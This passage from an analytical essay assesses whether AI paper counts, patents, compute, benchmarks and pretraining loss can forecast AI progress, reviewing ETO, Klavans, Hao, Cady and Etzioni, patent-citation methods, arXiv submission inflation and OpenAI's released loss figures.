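ETO does not explain the drop. Possible causes include the borrowed weights, the changed variable, the sparser citation data and the pandemic, which disrupted publishing worldwide. Any of these could recur in some form, so a record from live use is more informative than a backtest.

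The replacement is a neural network that uses 141 features, including past publication counts, the number of preprints, collaboration between countries and the age of the cluster. ETO trained it on forecast years from 2015 to 2022 and reports "huge gains in predictive power" on test data compared with the four-variable approach.

The test is easier than real forecasting, however. ETO held out 20% of the clusters rather than the later years. No cluster appears in both training and testing, but the network can still learn from the training clusters which kinds of topic took off in, say, 2022 to 2025, and apply this to test clusters from the same years. A real forecaster has no examples from the future. If ETO trained the network on the clusters rebuilt in December 2025, as seems likely, later citations also shaped every cluster in the test. Training on forecast years up to 2018 and testing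 on 2022 would fix the first problem, because the outcomes of the 2018 forecasts were known by the end of 2021.

The network's current forecasts cover 2026 to 2028. They include AI clusters on vision-language models for controlling robots and on AI agents in space exploration, both already in the top 1% for recent growth.

### Changing the model or the target

The group behind the 2020 model kept working on it, partly under contract to CSET. *An Improved Practical Approach to Forecasting Exceptional Growth in Research* (Boyack and Klavans, 2022) tested 81 indicators on 20,747 clusters, with 2016 as the forecast year. Murdick and Klavans report that this work met the FUSE benchmarks in most fields, and that the largest gains came from improving the clusters rather than the indicators. This is consistent with CSET's unstable results for AI, where changing the random seed alone changed the score.

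In their 2026 study, Murdick and Klavans switched from predicting exceptional growth to predicting a cluster's future citations per paper. Their model explains 67% of the variation between clusters for 2018 and 73% for 2021. These percentages are not comparable with a CSI, because average citations are much easier to predict than a rare jump in growth, and a cluster's past influence is a good guide to its future influence. When they applied the 2021 equations to the 2018 clusters, the model still explained 60%. This shows that the relationships are fairly stable, but the test runs backwards in time. They also tested the model forwards for total citations, and almost all of its explanatory power carried over. They consider the model good enough to separate areas of higher and lower impact, but not to forecast individual breakthroughs.

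Other researchers have tried to forecast individual ideas instead of clusters. *Predicting the Impact of Scientific Concepts Using Full-Text Features* (McKeown, Daume and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that predicts whether the use of a given technical term will grow. From articles published between 1997 and 2003, it correctly predicted that "microRNA" would become prominent in 2004 to 2007. The full text of 3.8 million articles predicted a term's future better than authors, citations and other metadata did, even with 48 million metadata records added. Combining text and metadata worked best. This suggests that tech mining loses useful information when it relies on abstracts and counts. But the user has to supply the term, so the system can assess a new idea only after somebody has noticed it.

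Link prediction removes that requirement, at least for combinations of known ideas. The researcher builds a network of concepts, connects two concepts when a paper uses them together, and predicts which unconnected pairs will be connected next. Krenn and colleagues applied this method to AI in 2023. Gu and Krenn (2024) combined a concept network with citation data to try to predict which unconnected pairs would lead to the most impactful research.

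Low base rates are a severe problem for this method. A hypothetical network of 10,000 concepts has about 50 million possible pairs. If researchers later connect 50,000 of them, a model that flags 80% of those pairs and 5% of the rest would produce 40,000 correct flags and about 2.5 million false alarms, a precision of 1.6%. Such a model could still help a researcher looking for project ideas, who can easily discard bad suggestions, but its flags would be of little use for forecasting where a field is going.

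## Whether AI papers and patents track what AI can do

Even a perfect forecast of publication counts would be of little use for forecasting AI if the counts didn't track what AI can do. Two forecasts from 2019 provide a simple way to check whether they do, because both used AI papers to predict changes that should be visible by now.

### Two forecasts from 2019

Hao (2019), in *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*, suggested that the era of deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, might soon end. Most of the decade's advances had come from deep learning. For the article, *MIT Technology Review* downloaded every abstract in arXiv's "artificial intelligence" section up to November 2018 and tracked the words in them. "Logic," "rule" and similar terms had declined as researchers gave up on writing rules by hand, while "data" and "network" had risen.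 Neural networks had overtaken rival methods during the 2010s, and mentions of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, were climbing fast.

The forecast that deep learning would end came from a historical pattern, not from any of these trends. Hao argued that each decade had its own dominant technique, from neural networks in the 1960s to support vector machines in the 2000s and neural networks again in the 2010s. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos expected the 2020s to be no different. The papers could not support most of this pattern, because arXiv's AI section goes back only to 1993. The papers since then are some evidence against it, since Hao describes steady competition between several methods through the 1990s and 2000s.

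Hao's forecast has failed so far. Nearly seven years into the 2020s, the leading AI systems are still deep neural networks. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by the chief science officer of the AI developer Anthropic, describes how developers first train these systems to predict text and then apply reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning did become important, but as an addition to deep learning rather than a replacement. Extending the trend in word counts, without assuming a ten-year cycle, would have produced a better forecast than Hao's.

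In two cases, however, the number of papers surged after AI's capabilities had advanced, so a forecaster watching the counts would have learned of the advance afterwards. By Hao's account, work on neural networks took off after Geoffrey Hinton's team won an image-recognition contest in 2012 by more than 10 percentage points. Interest in reinforcement learning jumped after the Go program AlphaGo showed its strength in October 2015.

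The Allen Institute for AI made a more precise forecast that year in *China May Overtake US in AI Research*. Cady and Etzioni analysed more than two million AI papers published up to the end of 2018 and ranked each year's papers by citations. In 2018 the United States had a 29% share of the top 10% of papers and China had 26.5%. By fitting straight lines to the last five years of data, they projected that China would overtake the United States in early 2020 for the top 10% of papers and in 2025 for the top 1%.

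The first date was about right. CSET later found that China published half as many AI papers in the top 5% by citations as the US in 2010, and as many in 2019. The top 5% is a stricter group than the top 10%, so Cady and Etzioni's trend lines imply that China would match the US there sometime after 2020, and it probably did so a little early. The two analyses defined AI papers differently, though, so a gap of a year or so means little. The 2025 date is harder to judge because papers from that year have had little time to collect citations.

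This forecast was easier to make than Hao's. The gap was only 2.5 percentage points, the first crossing was little more than a year away, and national shares change slowly. Even so, the predicted date was sensitive to the counting rules. Cady and Etzioni classed any institution with a web address ending in .com or .edu as American, and their list of top Chinese institutions omitted Microsoft Research Asia. The gap was closing by roughly two points a year, so a two-point error in measuring it would move the crossing by about a year.

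Cady and Etzioni were forecasting citations, and a Chinese lead in citations in 2020 would not show which country had the better AI systems. Even measures of research quality differed, as Cady and Etzioni found the United States still firmly ahead in best-paper awards.

### The order of papers, patents and products

Tech mining can give early warning of a new product only if papers and patents come before it. In 1997 Watts and Porter proposed a standard order: papers on basic research, then engineering papers, then patents, then newspaper stories as the technology comes into use. In *Patent and publishing activity sequence over a technology's life cycle* (2011), Järvenpää, Mäkinen and Seppänen checked this order for three technologies by finding the first year each technology's name appeared in a title or headline.

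| Source | Biodiesel | Laser cladding | Blue LEDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science Citation Index (basic research) | 1992 | 1980 | 1975 |
| Compendex (engineering) | 1992 | 1981 | 1976 |
| US patents | 1995 | 1993 | 1988 |
| English-language news | 1992 | 2006 | 1983 |

Only laser cladding, a way of coating metal parts, followed the expected order. Newspapers wrote about biodiesel in the same year as the first papers, and about blue LEDs five years before the first patent. Järvenpää and colleagues concluded that the order can hold when science drives a technology. But they also concluded that analysts can determine the order only afterwards, which makes it a poor basis for forecasting.

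Some of the disorder may come from the narrow search. Järvenpää and colleagues searched only titles and only US patents, and found 11 patents on laser cladding, while a broader search by other researchers had found 580. The first patents may therefore be older than the table suggests.

The delay between the first paper and the first patent also varied, from three years for biodiesel to 13 years for the other two. Glavackij and colleagues cite four to five years. A working product can take even longer. Papers on blue LEDs date from 1975, but it was 1989 before researchers built the type that later reached the market. A forecaster in 1976 could have seen that people were working on blue LEDs, but not when they would succeed.

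Three technologies are too few to say how often the order holds, and none of them is AI. AI may follow the order even less closely, because a developer can sell access to a model soon after training it and need not publish the method. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 with a technical report that left out the model's size, its training data and the amount of computing used.

### Improvement rates from patent citations

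Citations between patents are a better guide to performance than the number of patents. In the best-known work on these citations, Christopher Magee, Giorgio Triulzi and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology group patents into technologies, such as solar cells or batteries. They assume that each technology's performance improves by a roughly constant percentage a year, and try to predict that percentage from the patents.

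In *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data* (2020), Triulzi, Alstott and Magee used patent data to predict how fast 30 technologies with known performance histories improved. The best predictor was how central a technology's patents were in the network of citations between US patents, after adjusting for age and field. They tested this by repeatedly fitting the relationship to some of the technologies and predicting the rest. Central patents plausibly matter because they link many lines of invention, so a technology with such patents can benefit from advances made elsewhere.

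Singh, Triulzi and Magee then applied the method to 1,757 technologies covering nearly all US patents, in *Technological improvement rate predictions for all technologies* (2021). They estimated that more than 80% of these improve by less than 25% a year, and that the fastest are mostly in software and networking.

This is the strongest case for using patents, because it predicts performance rather than further patenting. It also fits with software generally having improved faster than most machinery. But the researchers could check only 30 of the technologies against measured performance, so the other estimates assume the same relationship holds well beyond those 30. With so few cases, the error for any single technology could be large.

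The method is also poorly suited to the main questions about AI. It gives each technology one steady rate of improvement, so it can't predict an acceleration, and a forecaster can't tell from a percentage improvement which new tasks a system will be able to do. Patents may also cover AI badly, since a company that keeps a training method secret doesn't patent it. Järvenpää and colleagues point out that some inventions are not patentable, that companies patent to block rivals, and that policy changes can cause surges in filing.

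### Flat counts at companies and inflated counts elsewhere

From 2013 to 2019, Apple, Amazon, Facebook, Google and Microsoft published AI papers at a roughly constant rate, while their job postings for researchers with machine-learning skills rose more than sevenfold. Page and Heston (2020), in *The U.S. AI Industry's Demand for AI-Skilled Researchers Is Increasing*, used the postings as a rough measure of research activity. Among 20 companies, those with more postings also had more researchers. The five firms' machine-learning research staff grew by 27% in the year to June 2020, roughly comparable to the 38% a year implied by a sevenfold rise in postings over six years.

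Page and Heston offer three possible explanations but did not test which was right. The companies may have chosen to publish less of their work, more of it may have been unsuitable for publication, or each paper may have taken more effort. Any of these would make the count misleading, since AI progressed rapidly in those years. In 2017, for example, Google researchers introduced the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, in a paper that added only one to the count.

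More recently, counts for the research literature as a whole have had the opposite problem. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions grew about 10% a year over the first eight years and 40% a year over the last two. Boboris names AI tools as one cause and reports a sharp increase in submissions per author. Scientific progress is very unlikely to have sped up by the same amount.

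Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues found in *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2025) that researchers posted more papers after they took up language models, and that polished writing stopped being a good sign of a paper's quality. Simple text-based filters may therefore be worse at removing weak papers than they used to be.

Klavans and colleagues measured a topic by its share of all papers, which cancels out this inflation only if every field is inflated equally. Some fields are probably inflated more than others. Avasthi (2026), a critic of arXiv's new rules, writes that submissions to its AI category grew more than sixfold over two years while total submissions doubled, which would mean that AI's share tripled. Some of that growth must reflect real interest in AI, but the count alone doesn't show how much came from interest and how much from easier writing.

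Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each submitter to two papers a month. The cap may change who submits and when, so a forecaster comparing arXiv data from 2027 with data from 2025 will have to allow for it.

Some of the most informative research is never published. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and said the aim was to remove information that could accelerate other developers. This is a serious problem for tech mining, because companies have the strongest reason to withhold the results that would speed up AI the most.

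### Compute, benchmarks and pretraining loss

Compute, the amount of calculation used to develop a model, is one indicator that is closer to what AI can do than papers and patents are. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) finds that OpenAI's research and training compute and its models' time horizon grew exponentially at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025. A model's time horizon is the time a person needs to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The compute figures involve guesswork about chips, prices and utilisation.

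When two measures both rise over time, their correlation is limited evidence that one tracks the other. The number of AI papers also grew exponentially, from just under 5,000 in 1985 to more than 143,000 in 2018 by Cady and Etzioni's count, so it would correlate with almost any measure of AI progress. Compute is a better-supported indicator because developers use it to train models and run experiments, but it doesn't account for better algorithms, which get more from the same compute. A more useful test of any indicator is whether it speeds up or slows down when growth in capabilities does.

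Benchmarks, standard sets of test tasks, measure capabilities most directly. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four capability metrics and compared how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four metrics showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Publication counts could hardly have predicted this acceleration, because OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024 without publishing a full account of its training.

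Benchmark scores can overstate practical ability, however. In its *Notes* for March 2026, METR reported that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed a popular benchmark's tests. Benchmarks also become useless for tracking progress once models solve nearly all of the tasks. Few benchmark scales have a natural unit, so whether progress looks steady or accelerating depends partly on the choice of scale.

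Pretraining loss avoids the problem of solved tasks. It measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, before the reinforcement learning stage:

L = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(i)

Here n is the number of words or word fragments in the test text, and p(i) is the probability the model assigned to the i-th one, given the text before it. A lower L means better prediction. Perplexity is e to the power L. A perplexity of 4 means the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice between four equally likely options.

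In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist released loss figures for 13 OpenAI models, measured on the company's own code. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, acknowledges that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, perplexity fell about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it.

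This acceleration did not coincide with the one in capabilities. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from training after pretraining. For example, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss, but capability scores of 127 and 149.

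The reverse happened in 2026, when loss broke from its trend and two capability indices did not. To explain the gap, METR researchers have suggested that models differ in how well they use longer outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). *gw's Shortform* (2026), a comment on the forum LessWrong, offers a more ordinary explanation for the break in loss, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up quickly. If so, the break may reflect one company's difficulties more than the pace of AI in general, though with only 13 models it is hard to tell.

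Loss is therefore a good indicator of one stage of training but not of the whole system. Comparing loss between companies is also difficult, as Mowshowitz notes, because developers split text into fragments differently and use different data. Kaplan published Anthropic's curve in response to OpenAI's release, but observed that developers rarely share such figures. Unlike paper counts, which anyone can compile, loss is available to outsiders only when companies release it. Benchmark scores are the better starting point for most forecasts of capability, with compute and loss as evidence about whether the trend will continue.

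### Counts as a measure of research effort

Defenders of publication counts can reply that the counts are useful as a measure of research effort, even if they don't measure progress. Economists estimate research productivity by dividing a field's rate of improvement by the effort behind it, and publication records are one of the few sources on effort that go back decades. Tamay Besiroglu applied this approach to AI in *Are Models Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), using data on the performance of machine-learning models and estimates of research effort. Besiroglu found rapidly diminishing returns, meaning that each further advance took more research than the last.

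This is a sensible use, and it keeps the two things apart: benchmarks supply the progress and publication records supply the effort. But it works only if papers keep a stable relation to effort:

papers = effort × papers written per unit of effort × share of papers published

At the five technology companies, the number of papers stayed flat while effort, measured by job postings, rose sevenfold, so the product of the other two terms must have fallen to about a seventh of its earlier value. An economist who used those firms' papers to measure effort would have missed the growth in research and greatly overestimated each researcher's productivity. Language models cause the opposite error, because if they double the number of papers per researcher and nothing else changes, research productivity will appear to halve.

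Much of the recent growth in papers comes from authors submitting more often, and counting distinct authors instead of papers would reduce the error this causes. It would do less about the error from researchers who never publish, since they do not appear in the records. For companies, job postings and staff numbers are probably better measures.

Counts are more reliable for showing who works on what. CSET's comparison of Chinese and American papers uses them this way, and ETO's *Red-hot topics in AI research* uses the Map of Science to identify large and fast-growing areas. ETO argues that AI has a remarkably open research culture but grants that parts of it may be starting to shift. Such maps are most reliable for universities, which still publish most of what they do, and least reliable for the few companies that build the most capable models.
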